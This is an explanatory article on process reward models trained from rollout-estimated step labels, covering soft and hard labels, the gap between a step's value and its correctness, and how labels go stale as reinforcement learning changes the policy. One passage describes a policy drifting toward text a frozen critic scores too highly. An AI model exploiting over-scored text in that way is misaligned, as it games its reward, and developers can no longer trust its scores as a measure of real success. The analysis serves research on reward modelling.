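# Step labels estimated from rollouts, and why they go out of date as the policy changes

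## What is a rollout-estimated step label, and how is it used in training?

A rollout-estimated step label is an automatically generated score for one line of a large language model's working on a mathematics problem. A program can check the final answer by comparing it with the known one, but the working is harder to judge, and early projects paid people to mark it line by line. Rollout-estimated labels replace those marks. To label a line, a language model takes the solution up to and including that line and finishes it several times, and a program counts how many of the finished solutions reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the line gets the label 6/8, or 0.75. Developers then train a second model to predict these labels and use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out solutions and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned a reward.

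### Prefixes, values and advantages

Let x be a problem and a_1, ..., a_H the steps of a solution, where a step is normally one line or one paragraph. The prefix s is the problem plus the steps written so far. The language model is the policy π, which gives each possible next step a the probability π(a|s). When the solution is complete, a checker compares its final answer with the known one and gives an outcome reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. There is no reward before that. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup, treating the prefix as a state and the step as an action, in reinforcement learning terms.

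The value of a prefix s, written V^π(s), is the probability that policy π reaches the correct answer when it continues from s. This value depends on the policy, so the same partial solution may have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.2 under a weak one.

Reinforcement learning also has a quantity for taking one particular step a at s and following π from then on, usually written Q^π(s, a). In a board game or a robot's surroundings the two need separate treatment, because an opponent or chance has a say in what an action leads to. In text nothing intervenes. Writing step a after prefix s produces, with certainty, the longer prefix s + a. The step itself earns no reward, so all that counts is the chance of success from where it leaves the solution:

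Q^π(s, a) = V^π(s + a)

If a is the last step, the value of the completed solution is its outcome reward. A step's value equals the value of the prefix that ends with it, so one can label a step by appending it to the solution so far and using rollouts from there to estimate the value.

It follows that the value of a prefix is the average of the values one step later, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each step, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, spell out. Suppose that from some prefix the policy writes one of two steps. With probability 0.6 it writes a step that leads to a value of 0.9, and with probability 0.4 a step that leads to 0.4. The prefix is then worth 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, both under the same policy:

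A^π(s, a) = V^π(s + a) − V^π(s)

Here the advantages are +0.2 and −0.3, and their weighted average is zero, as it always is. Value and advantage can rank steps differently. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, but the first has the higher value because it starts from a more promising prefix.

### The labelling procedure

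Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the procedure. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea they take from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing it out many times. One model writes a complete solution. A script cuts the solution after step 1, after step 2 and so on, which gives one prefix per step. Another model, the "completer", then writes N continuations of each prefix through to a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout. The checker counts the K rollouts whose answer is right, and the count becomes a label in one of two ways:

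- soft label = K/N
- hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The completer is the labelling policy, π0. It can be a different model from the one that wrote the solution. In *Math-Shepherd*, several models of 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and LLemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, completed them with N = 8. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder set drawn from competitions.

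Later work has mostly used the same method at a larger scale. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts from every step. They dropped all steps after the first one labelled 0, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer matters once an error has occurred. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labelled about a million steps with eight rollouts each, or about eight million completions. The amount of computation required has led to shortcuts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a system called OmegaPRM uses binary search to find only the first wrong step. It tests the middle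 prefix, then moves to the later or earlier half depending on the result, so a sixteen-step solution needs about four tests.

A small case shows what the labels look like. A train covers 150 km at 60 km/h and returns at 50 km/h; what is its average speed over the whole trip? The right answer is 300 km divided by 5.5 hours, about 54.5 km/h. Suppose a model writes a four-step solution that goes wrong at step 3, and the completer, with N = 8, gives these counts:

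| Prefix ends after | Right answers | Soft label | Standard error | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The way out takes 2.5 hours." | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2. "The way back takes 3 hours." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3. "The average speed is the mean of 60 and 50." | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 4. "So the answer is 55 km/h." | solution complete | 0 | none | 0 |

Nothing is left to complete after step 4, so its label is the outcome reward. After step 3, a single rollout corrected the mistake by going back to total distance divided by total time, and it reached the right answer. That one success is enough to give the faulty step a hard label of 1.

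### How far off a label can be

A soft label is an unbiased estimate of V^π0(s): over many repetitions of the procedure its average is the true value. A single label can miss by a good deal. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out that a second run from the same prefix may well give a different K. The count follows a binomial distribution, the one that governs repeated tosses of a biased coin, so the standard error of the label is

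√( V(1 − V) / N )

where V is the value under the labelling policy. Nobody knows V, and the table puts K/N in its place. With eight rollouts only nine different labels are possible, and the error is largest for prefixes of middling value, as Sun and colleagues note. At V = 0.5 it is 0.18. Getting it down to 0.05 would take a hundred rollouts for that one prefix.

Substituting K/N for the true value doesn't work when K/N is 0 or 1. If all eight rollouts fail, the estimated error is zero, even though a prefix with a true value of 0.3 would produce eight failures in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

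Advantage estimates are noisier than value estimates because subtracting one label from another combines the errors of both. In the table, step 2 seems to improve the chance of success by 0.125, but the standard error of that difference is 0.19, so the labels don't show whether the step helped. The drop of 0.75 at step 3 is clear because its standard error is only 0.17, so eight rollouts are enough to detect a serious mistake, though too few to rank two sensible steps.

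By contrast, the probability that a prefix gets a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − V)^N, which for N = 8 is already 0.57 at a value of 0.1 and 0.94 at a value of 0.3. A hard label therefore tests whether success is possible in a reasonable number of tries, and the test becomes easier to pass as N grows. Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their marks with hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. The hard labels matched 86 per cent of the time at N = 4, and less often with more rollouts. Wang and colleagues attributed the decline to false positives, which the formula predicts will increase with N.

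### From labels to a reward

Rollouts are too slow and too costly to repeat for every step anyone may want to score, so the next stage is to train a process reward model (PRM), a model that reads a prefix and predicts the label of its last step. Zhang and colleagues start from a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They fit it to hard labels with the cross-entropy loss and to soft labels with the squared error. For a score f and a label y the cross-entropy is

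−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

If one prefix were labelled many times, the score that minimises either loss would be the average of those labels. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore estimates V^π0(s), and one trained on hard labels estimates 1 − (1 − V^π0(s))^N. Wang and colleagues used hard labels for their PRM, mainly because a standard language-modelling pipeline can train on them without changes. They found no substantial difference in how well the two versions picked out good solutions.

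The PRM's parameters are then fixed, with no further training. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) explicitly freezes both the PRM and the policy in its set-up for searching among candidate solutions. In reinforcement learning, the PRM stays fixed while the policy changes. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026), for example, a publicly released PRM runs on a separate server from the software agent being trained and scores the agent's latest step whenever the training program requests it.

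Wang and colleagues use the scores to reward the policy at the end of every step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead follows PURE, a method that takes roughly the lowest step score as the return for the whole solution, so good steps cannot make up for a bad one.

### Policy gradient and PPO

A policy gradient method samples solutions from the current policy and adjusts the model's parameters so that steps with a positive advantage become more probable and steps with a negative advantage less so. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write the direction of the adjustment as

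g = E( Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) · A^π(s_t, a_t) )

where ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of a step fastest, and E is the average over solutions sampled from π. The policy π appears twice, as the source of the solutions and as the policy whose advantage does the weighting. The true advantage is unknown, so a trainer has to put an estimate in its place. One choice is the outcome reward minus a baseline, a number that depends only on the prefix. The baseline leaves the average of g unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1 and no adjustment can raise them all together, but a good one makes g much less noisy.

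Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, gets several rounds of updates out of each batch of samples. During those rounds the policy moves away from π_old, the version that produced the batch, and PPO keeps the move small. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, and Â the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

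min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. In a language model the action is usually a single token, a word or part of a word. If a token had probability 0.10 when the batch was sampled and its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.12; if the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding any decrease below 0.08. On seven simulated robot tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

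The limits apply to one batch at a time. For the next batch, the current policy becomes the new π_old, so a token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable as it was at the start. To limit how far the policy moves in total, trainers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence between the current policy and the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate Â, PPO normally uses a critic, which is a value model trained alongside the policy, while VinePPO uses fresh rollouts from the current policy.

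### Where the two policies part company

Suppose a developer uses the same model to generate the rollouts and to start reinforcement learning. Until training starts, π and π0 are identical, so the PRM's scores describe the policy about to be trained as well as any learned model can. The first update changes π, but the labels and the PRM trained on them still describe π0. In *Math-Shepherd*, the policies differed from π0 even before training started, because LLemma-7B generated the completions while the policies to be trained were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B.

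From that point on a PRM score f(s) can be wrong about the current policy for two reasons, which Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate by adding and subtracting the value under the labelling policy:

f(s) − V^π(s) = ( f(s) − V^π0(s) ) + ( V^π0(s) − V^π(s) )

The bracket containing f is the approximation error, the mismatch between the PRM and the policy it learned from. The other bracket is the staleness of the value at that prefix. More rollouts and better PRM training reduce the approximation error but not the staleness. Qiao and colleagues consider a PRM that scores the work of a different, unchanging model, so the staleness at each prefix is fixed. The same algebra holds in reinforcement learning, but the staleness can change with every policy update.

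Wang and colleagues may have seen an early sign of this. Before PPO, the PRM's picks from 256 Mistral-7B solutions per problem were correct on 37.3 per cent of 500 MATH problems, against 35.1 per cent for a majority vote among the same solutions. After PPO, the PRM's picks reached 41.1 per cent and the vote 42.3. On GSM8K the PRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. That is consistent with staleness, but also with approximation error, since the trained policy may write solutions unlike any the PRM had seen. They ran no test to distinguish the two. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) draw the pipeline as a loop in which the improved policy supplies the data for the next PRM. Wang and colleagues completed one round and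 left further rounds to future work.

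## Whose chance of success does the label measure?

Even before training changes the policy, a step label depends on both the prefix and the model that completes it. Suppose a problem asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13, and a solution begins, "By Fermat's little theorem 7^12 leaves remainder 1, so only 7^4 matters." This step is correct and useful, and the solver now only has to work out that 7^4 = 2401 leaves remainder 9. A strong model gets this right nearly every time, while a weak one may make arithmetic mistakes and succeed only once in eight tries. The same step would then be labelled 1 using the strong model's rollouts and 0.125 using the weak model's.

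Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and a solution begins, "Cancel the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator, which leaves 1/4." The step is wrong because cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. But 1/4 is the right answer, and almost any model that continues from this step will give it. The label is therefore close to 1, and a better labelling policy would not lower it.

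So a step's correctness, the labelling policy's chance of success after it, and another policy's chance of success after it are three different things. Notation sometimes hides the difference. Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is right given the problem and the steps so far, with no symbol for the model that finishes the solution. Omitting the model is harmless as long as only one is involved.

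### Value is a poor guide to correctness

Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, but that a model trained on rollout labels is a value model, because it predicts future success. They attribute the noise in these labels to both kinds of case above, in which models completing the solution reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a correct one.

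Their evidence comes from *ProcessBench*, a benchmark by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues that tests correctness alone. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error, if there was one. A model has to find that step or conclude that the solution is sound. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by rollouts and once by having a 72-billion-parameter model check each step, and trained one PRM on each set of labels. They scored both by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors located and the share of sound solutions passed. The PRM trained on the checker's labels scored 46.5, and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1. A third PRM, trained on only 264,000 samples labelled by people, scored 56.5.

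The order reversed when the same three PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on rollout labels was right 65.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for the checker's labels and 64.9 per cent for human labels. A one-point gap is weak evidence, but we would expect this order if rollout labels teach a model to predict the outcome.

The rollout-trained PRM passed 91.2 per cent of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems but only 41.3 per cent of those to the harder olympiad problems. The PRM trained on the checker's labels passed 99.0 and 97.1 per cent. Difficulty doesn't make a correct step any less correct, but it lowers the chance of reaching the right answer from it, so this looks like the Fermat case repeated across many problems.

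Rollout labels can also be too lenient. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels passed 93.8 per cent of the error-free olympiad solutions but located only 7.4 per cent of the errors in the others. It did worst where a flawed step had led to a right answer, as in the example of the cancelled sixes, locating the error in 4.3 per cent of the benchmark's 161 olympiad solutions of this kind. The same base model trained on human labels located the error in 31.7 per cent of them.

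Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions, about 40 per cent, for which the rollouts and the checking model agreed on where the error was. The checking model also makes many mistakes (it scores 61.2 on the benchmark), so the rollouts aren't wrong in every disagreement. Still, a PRM trained on the remaining solutions located errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the checking model's labels.

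The difference between value and correctness also affects how to combine scores over a solution. If each score were the probability that its own step is correct, multiplying them might give a fair estimate for the whole solution. But values all estimate the same future event from different points, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. If ten prefixes in a row each have a value of 0.9, their product is 0.35, though the chance of success is still 0.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts. They report that it picks better solutions, although in their results for the published Math-Shepherd PRM, the last score, the product and the minimum are within half a point of one another.

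### A hard label measures a stronger policy

For a prefix whose value under the labelling policy is p, hard labels from N rollouts average 1 − (1 − p)^N, as explained earlier. This is also a value, though of a different policy: one that takes N independent tries from the prefix and hands in a right answer if it has found one. No ordinary model works like this, because choosing the right try requires knowing the answer. But the policy is well defined, and it is much stronger than the one that wrote the rollouts. For N = 8:

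| Value with one try (p) | Average hard label | Excess over p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

Even a PRM that learned its hard labels perfectly would therefore overstate the chance of success of the same policy that was used to generate them, by a wide margin for prefixes of low or moderate value.

The formula rises with p, so hard labels rank prefixes correctly on average, but they can misrank changes in value, which matters to anyone who computes advantages from such a PRM. Suppose one step lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.2, a drop of 0.30, and another lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, a drop of 0.15. The average hard label falls by 0.16 for the first step and 0.50 for the second, so the more damaging step looks like the smaller mistake.

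Zhang and colleagues recommend hard labels because they wanted the labels to reflect whether a step is correct. They tried counting a step as correct only if its success rate passed a threshold, and found that as they raised the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, the PRM got worse at locating errors and at picking solutions. Counting a step as wrong only when all eight rollouts fail worked best. This plausibly helps because a sufficiently capable solver should be able to finish from a correct step, and eight tries by a middling solver stand in for one try by a better one. However, this rule labels a wrong step as correct whenever even one rollout recovers from it.

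### Two sources of error in one score

Qiao and colleagues split a PRM's error about a policy into the PRM's approximation error and the gap between the labelling policy's value and the value of the policy being predicted. Suppose the strong model in the Fermat example supplied the labels, and a PRM trained on them scores the prefix at 0.95. The prefix's value is 1 under the strong model and 0.125 under the weak one. As a prediction about the weak model, the score is too high by 0.825, which is the sum of an approximation error of −0.05 and a gap of +0.875. The gap is negative where the policy being predicted is more likely to succeed than the labelling policy, as may happen once training has improved the former.

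The average error is the sum of the averages of its two parts, but the average squared error is the sum of their average squares plus twice the average of their product. If you measure each part on a different set of prefixes, you therefore can't tell how much of the average squared error comes from either one.

This matters for a test by Qiao and colleagues, who trained a PRM on a large set of problems with images, using 16 rollouts per prefix from InternVL2.5 models. They first tested it against rollouts from the same models. The PRM's errors were scattered around zero on held-out problems from one of the training sources, but were much larger on geometry problems from a source kept out of training. This is approximation error, since the rollout policy had not changed. Qiao and colleagues then had a weak model, InternVL2.5-2B, write 16 continuations from each prefix, and compared its success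 rate with the PRM's score. On average, the scores were too high on UniGeo, one of the PRM's training sources, and too high by a larger margin on MathVision, which it had not trained on.

The UniGeo result is reasonable evidence of a gap between policies, provided that approximation error there also averages out to about zero. Qiao and colleagues checked this on a different source. They plotted the total error on UniGeo, but they could have measured the gap directly, without the PRM, by subtracting the weak model's success rate from the labels the prefixes already had from the original rollouts. The MathVision problems were both new to the PRM and hard for the weak model, and the test can't separate the two effects. The overestimation persisted when a larger and newer model, InternVL3-8B, finished the solutions. The PRM's mean squared error on MathVision was then 0.203, of which 0.193 came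 from scores that were too high.

Their remedy combines several predictions of the same value and gives more weight to the lower ones. It cut the squared overestimation by about a quarter on average. But it always lowers the scores, whichever policy will finish the solution, so it could make them less accurate if that policy is stronger than the one used for labelling.

### How far published PRMs overestimate

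Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the total error for three published PRMs: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had released, the Math-Shepherd PRM, and ReasonEval-7B. Six language models of one to eight billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 500 MATH problems (MATH500) and 60 harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each model then finished every prefix of its own solutions eight times. The share of right answers stood in for the true value, and the average squared difference between score and share, known as the Brier score, measured the error. For the Qwen PRM the results were:

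| Finishing model | Solves MATH500 | Squared error, MATH500 | Solves AIME | Squared error, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.24 | 0.4% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.20 | 2.7% | 0.23 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.16 | 7.8% | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.15 | 9.3% | 0.33 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.15 | 14.1% | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.29 |

Scores that were too high account for 71 to 92 per cent of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the model, and at least 96 per cent on AIME.

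Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation grows with weaker models and with harder problems. On MATH500 the error rises steadily from the best model to the worst, but on AIME the weakest model has the smallest error and the model that solves the most problems has the largest. Harder problems raised the error for five of the six models. The exception is probably because the PRM scored each model's own solutions. A one-billion-parameter model's attempts at an AIME problem probably go visibly wrong early on, and the PRM rightly gives them low scores. Both the policy and the prefixes change from row to row, so the differences between rows don't cleanly measure the gap between policies.

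There is one prefix that all six models share, the bare problem before anyone has written a step. Park and colleagues used the PRM's score at that point to decide how many solutions to sample. If one try succeeds with probability p, the number of tries needed for a 99 per cent chance of at least one right answer is

log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. This is the hard-label formula solved for N. The Qwen PRM's scores led to an average of 1.04 samples per MATH500 problem, and the figure was the same for all six models. It could hardly have been otherwise, because the PRM has no input that identifies the model. The other two PRMs asked for more samples, but again the same number for every model.

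Yet the average value of these bare problems is 0.23 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The PRM's approximation error on them is the same for both models, so its average error is 0.57 higher for the Llama model entirely because the policies differ.

One sample is enough only if the PRM's score is at least 0.99, so an average of 1.04 samples means that at least 96 per cent of the MATH500 problems got a score that high. On AIME the average was 1.25 samples, so at least three quarters of the problems scored 0.99 or more, although none of the six models solves more than about one in seven. A gap between policies could explain such high AIME scores only if the labelling policy solved most AIME problems at the first try. The labels came from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, and Qwen-2.5-7B, a close relative, solves 9 per cent.

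A better explanation is how Zhang and colleagues made the labels. They used hard labels, which are positive if any of the labelling policy's eight tries succeeds, and then discarded solutions where the checking model disagreed, which pushed the PRM further towards judging correctness. A bare problem contains no mistakes, so a score near 1 is sensible as a judgement of whether anything has gone wrong so far, but it is a very bad estimate of whether a small model will solve an AIME problem. The PRM was also trained only on labels at the ends of steps, so it had no training on bare problems.

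For prefixes further into a solution, nobody has separated the two parts of the error. That would take rollouts from the labelling policy on the same prefixes, which Park and colleagues did not collect. Qwen-2.5-7B is the nearest thing to a control, because its values should be fairly close to those of the labelling policy. Its squared error is still 0.10 on MATH500 and 0.29 on AIME. Most of that error probably comes from the eight tries, the filtering towards correctness, or ordinary failure on unfamiliar problems, rather than from the difference between the two policies.

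Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the PRM on rollouts from the model whose chance of success it was meant to estimate, using 500 problems from the MATH training set. On MATH500, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.10 to 0.08 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The gain was much larger for Llama, where the mismatch was larger. But on AIME, the error for Qwen-2.5-7B also fell from 0.29 to 0.07. Fine-tuning on fresh rollouts reduces both kinds of error at once, so it is useful in practice but doesn't help distinguish them.

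### Ranking can survive bad calibration

Some uses of a PRM need only the order of its scores. Park and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the true values preserves their order, so a PRM can be wrong about every probability and still pick the best candidate. The Qwen PRM's scores on MATH500 were least accurate for Llama-3.2-1B, yet using them to choose among 64 of that model's solutions raised the share of right answers from 23 to 48 per cent. Park and colleagues found ReasonEval fairly well calibrated from the start, but its choices among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B were right only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a single random solution.

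The argument from increasing transformations requires the same transformation to apply at every prefix. Hard labels meet this condition, but a change of policy may not. Suppose one prefix sets up a problem in algebra and another sets it up in geometry, and the labelling policy succeeds from them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. A second policy, weaker overall but better at geometry than at algebra, succeeds with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. A PRM that predicted the labelling policy's probabilities exactly would favour the algebra prefix, which is the wrong choice for the second policy. No rescaling of its scores could correct this without reversing the order for the labelling policy.

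## Why do the labels go out of date when training changes the policy?

After a few hundred reinforcement learning updates, the current policy may correctly finish a given partial solution more often than the labelling policy did. It also writes partial solutions that the labelling policy never wrote. Both changes can make a PRM's scores less accurate, but relabelling the old partial solutions would fix only the errors caused by the first.

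### Old prefixes with new values, and new prefixes with no labels

In the train problem, the prefix ending in "The way out takes 2.5 hours" had a label of 0.75, because the labelling policy sometimes went on to average the two speeds. Suppose training stops the policy from making this mistake, so that it now succeeds from the same prefix 95 per cent of the time. The label may have been exactly right for the labelling policy, but it is now stale, because it is 0.20 too low for the current policy.

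Suppose the trained policy also begins some solutions with "The average speed is the harmonic mean, 6000/110." This is correct, but no solution in the labelled data began that way. The PRM has to extrapolate from the prefixes it trained on, so its estimate of the labelling policy's value here may be badly wrong. New prefixes therefore tend to raise the approximation error, even if the two policies are equally good at finishing every prefix.

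Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, use a model that predicts the chance of success from a prefix. They note that this chance may change for the same prefix as the policy changes, so they keep updating the model with recent rollouts. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), notes that the policy also gradually writes responses unlike the reward model's training data, which can leave the scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

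*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that trainers usually keep the reward model fixed to give the policy a stable objective, and update the critic after every batch because expected returns change with the policy. A PRM trained on rollout labels learns the same kind of quantity as a critic but stays fixed like a reward model.

Two experiments with frozen scorers isolate the effect of new text, because in both the scorer judged whole attempts after they had ended. A finished attempt has a value of 0 or 1 regardless of which policy wrote it, so staleness is zero and any growth in the error must be approximation error.

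The scorer in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) was a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it on answers from four other language models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout a run of 25,600 sampled answers. So a frozen scorer can remain as accurate as it was while the policy writes a lot of new text, at least with a small model and a short run.

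Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, got a less steady result over 300 steps. They took the critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics problems, froze it, and converted its score at the end of each attempt into a reward of 1 or 0, using a cut-off fitted to 512 attempts by the starting policy. At first, the share of attempts rewarded exceeded the share that were right by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The critic still ranked right attempts above wrong ones as well as before, so the problem was the cut-off. They attribute this to the policy moving towards attempts that the critic scores highly, so that more wrong ones scored above the cut-off. This is a general hazard of the second change, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including text whose score is too high.

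In another of their runs, the reward was the score itself, partly corrected for length, with no cut-off. The share of attempts that finished within the token limit fell from 0.36 to 0.02, so the critic was mostly scoring unfinished text, unlike the attempts it had been trained on. This time its ranking also got worse, and the probability that a right attempt outscored a wrong one fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250.

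*Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on the error from training on older batches, and its proof also treats the two changes separately. One term covers the difference between the states that the older and newer policies visit, and a different step covers the use of the older policy's advantages in place of the current ones.

### How far can a value move?

A small change in the policy can change the values only slightly, and the size of that change can be bounded. Let C be the set of completions of a prefix s that reach the right answer. Membership in C depends on the checker, not on which policy wrote the completion. The value of s under a policy is the probability that the policy's completion falls in C, so the values under the old and new policies are the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

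The largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event is their total variation distance, written TV. The change in value can't exceed it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits TV in turn by the KL divergence:

|V^π(s) − V^π0(s)| ≤ TV ≤ √( KL / 2 )

Both TV and KL here compare the two policies' distributions over whole completions of s.

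| KL between completions (nats) | Largest possible change in value |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

At a KL divergence of 2, the formula gives a bound of 1, which allows any change. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter for large divergences, but it only lowers the bound to √(1 − e^−2), or about 0.93.

These figures are ceilings on how far the value can move, and the actual change can be much smaller. Suppose training changes a policy's wording but not its mathematics, so that it begins the next line with "So" 10 per cent of the time instead of 90, and with "Thus" otherwise. If the policy continues the same way after either word, the KL between completions is 1.76 nats and the ceiling is 0.94, but the value doesn't change.

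Real changes can come close to the ceiling, however. Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards shifts probability from wrong completions to right ones, which changes the value the most for a given KL. If a prefix has a value of 0.5, and training makes every right completion 1.2 times as probable and every wrong one 0.8 times as probable, the value rises by 0.10, to 0.6. The KL is 0.020, for which the ceiling on the change is also 0.10.

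The formula uses the KL of whole completions, while training programs commonly log an average per token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the chain rule that relates the two. It says that the KL of a completion is the sum of the KLs at its tokens, each averaged over the text that leads up to that token. In one of the paper's examples, the KL at any token is at most 0.0001 and a response has 4,096 tokens, so the sum can reach 0.41 nats, which allows a value to move by up to 0.45.

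*The Imitation Game* (2026) describes a training run in which the KL between the current policy and the starting model stayed below 0.004, while the average response grew from about 850 to 1,330 tokens. The paper treats the low KL as confirmation that the model improved without moving far from its original distribution. But if the figure is an average per token, the KL of a whole response could have been as high as 5 nats, and the bound doesn't limit how much the values of prefixes early in a solution could have changed.

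Labels on later prefixes can change less because fewer tokens remain. At 0.004 nats per token, the ceiling on the change is 0.32 with 50 tokens to go and 0.14 with 10 to go. It is zero at the end of the solution because the outcome is settled. The real KL is unlikely to be spread so evenly, but labels near the end of a solution can still generally change the least.

The chain rule also shows how the two changes share one total. For any number of steps t,

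KL of the whole solution = KL of the first t steps + average KL of the rest

where the average is over the prefixes that the labelling policy writes. The first term on the right limits how different the new prefixes can be from the old ones, and the second limits how far the values at the old prefixes can move. A small total therefore keeps both changes small on average.

A small KL over whole solutions doesn't guarantee a low ceiling at every prefix. *Trust Region Masking* constructs a case in which two policies differ by 1 nat at one rare prefix and agree everywhere else. If the labelling policy writes that prefix once in a thousand solutions, the KL of the whole solution is only 0.001, which would suggest a ceiling of 0.02, but the ceiling at the rare prefix is 0.71.

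In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) alternates between labelling, fitting a process reward model (PRM) and training the policy. In each round, a penalty keeps the new policy close to the one whose rollouts trained the current PRM. Choudhury explains that the PRM can become less accurate if the new policy moves too far from that one. To limit how stale the labels can get, the penalty must use the KL divergence from the policy that produced the rollouts. A penalty towards the starting model doesn't set this limit if another model supplied the rollouts, as LLemma-7B did for *Math-Shepherd*.

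### Uneven improvement reverses rankings

A label that is out of date by the same amount everywhere does little harm to comparisons between steps. Trouble starts when the policy improves more after some steps than after others. Suppose a problem asks for the sum 1·2 + 2·3 + ... + 20·21, and the policy starts in one of two ways, each half of the time:

- A: "Work out the twenty products and add them up."
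- B: "Each term is k² + k, so use the formulas for the sum of squares and the sum of the first twenty integers."

The labelling policy reaches the right answer, 3,080, in 60 per cent of its rollouts from A. It often gets the formula for the sum of squares wrong, so it succeeds in only 30 per cent from B. During training the policy learns the formula, perhaps from other problems, while its arithmetic barely improves. It then succeeds 65 per cent of the time from A and 90 per cent from B.

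| | Labelling policy | Current policy | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after A | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Value after B | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Value before the step | 0.45 | 0.775 | −0.325 |
| Advantage of A | +0.15 | −0.125 | |
| Advantage of B | −0.15 | +0.125 | |

Even a PRM that predicted the labelling policy's values with no approximation error would recommend A, although B is now a much better way to start. Both labels are too low, so checking whether the PRM overestimates would not reveal the problem.

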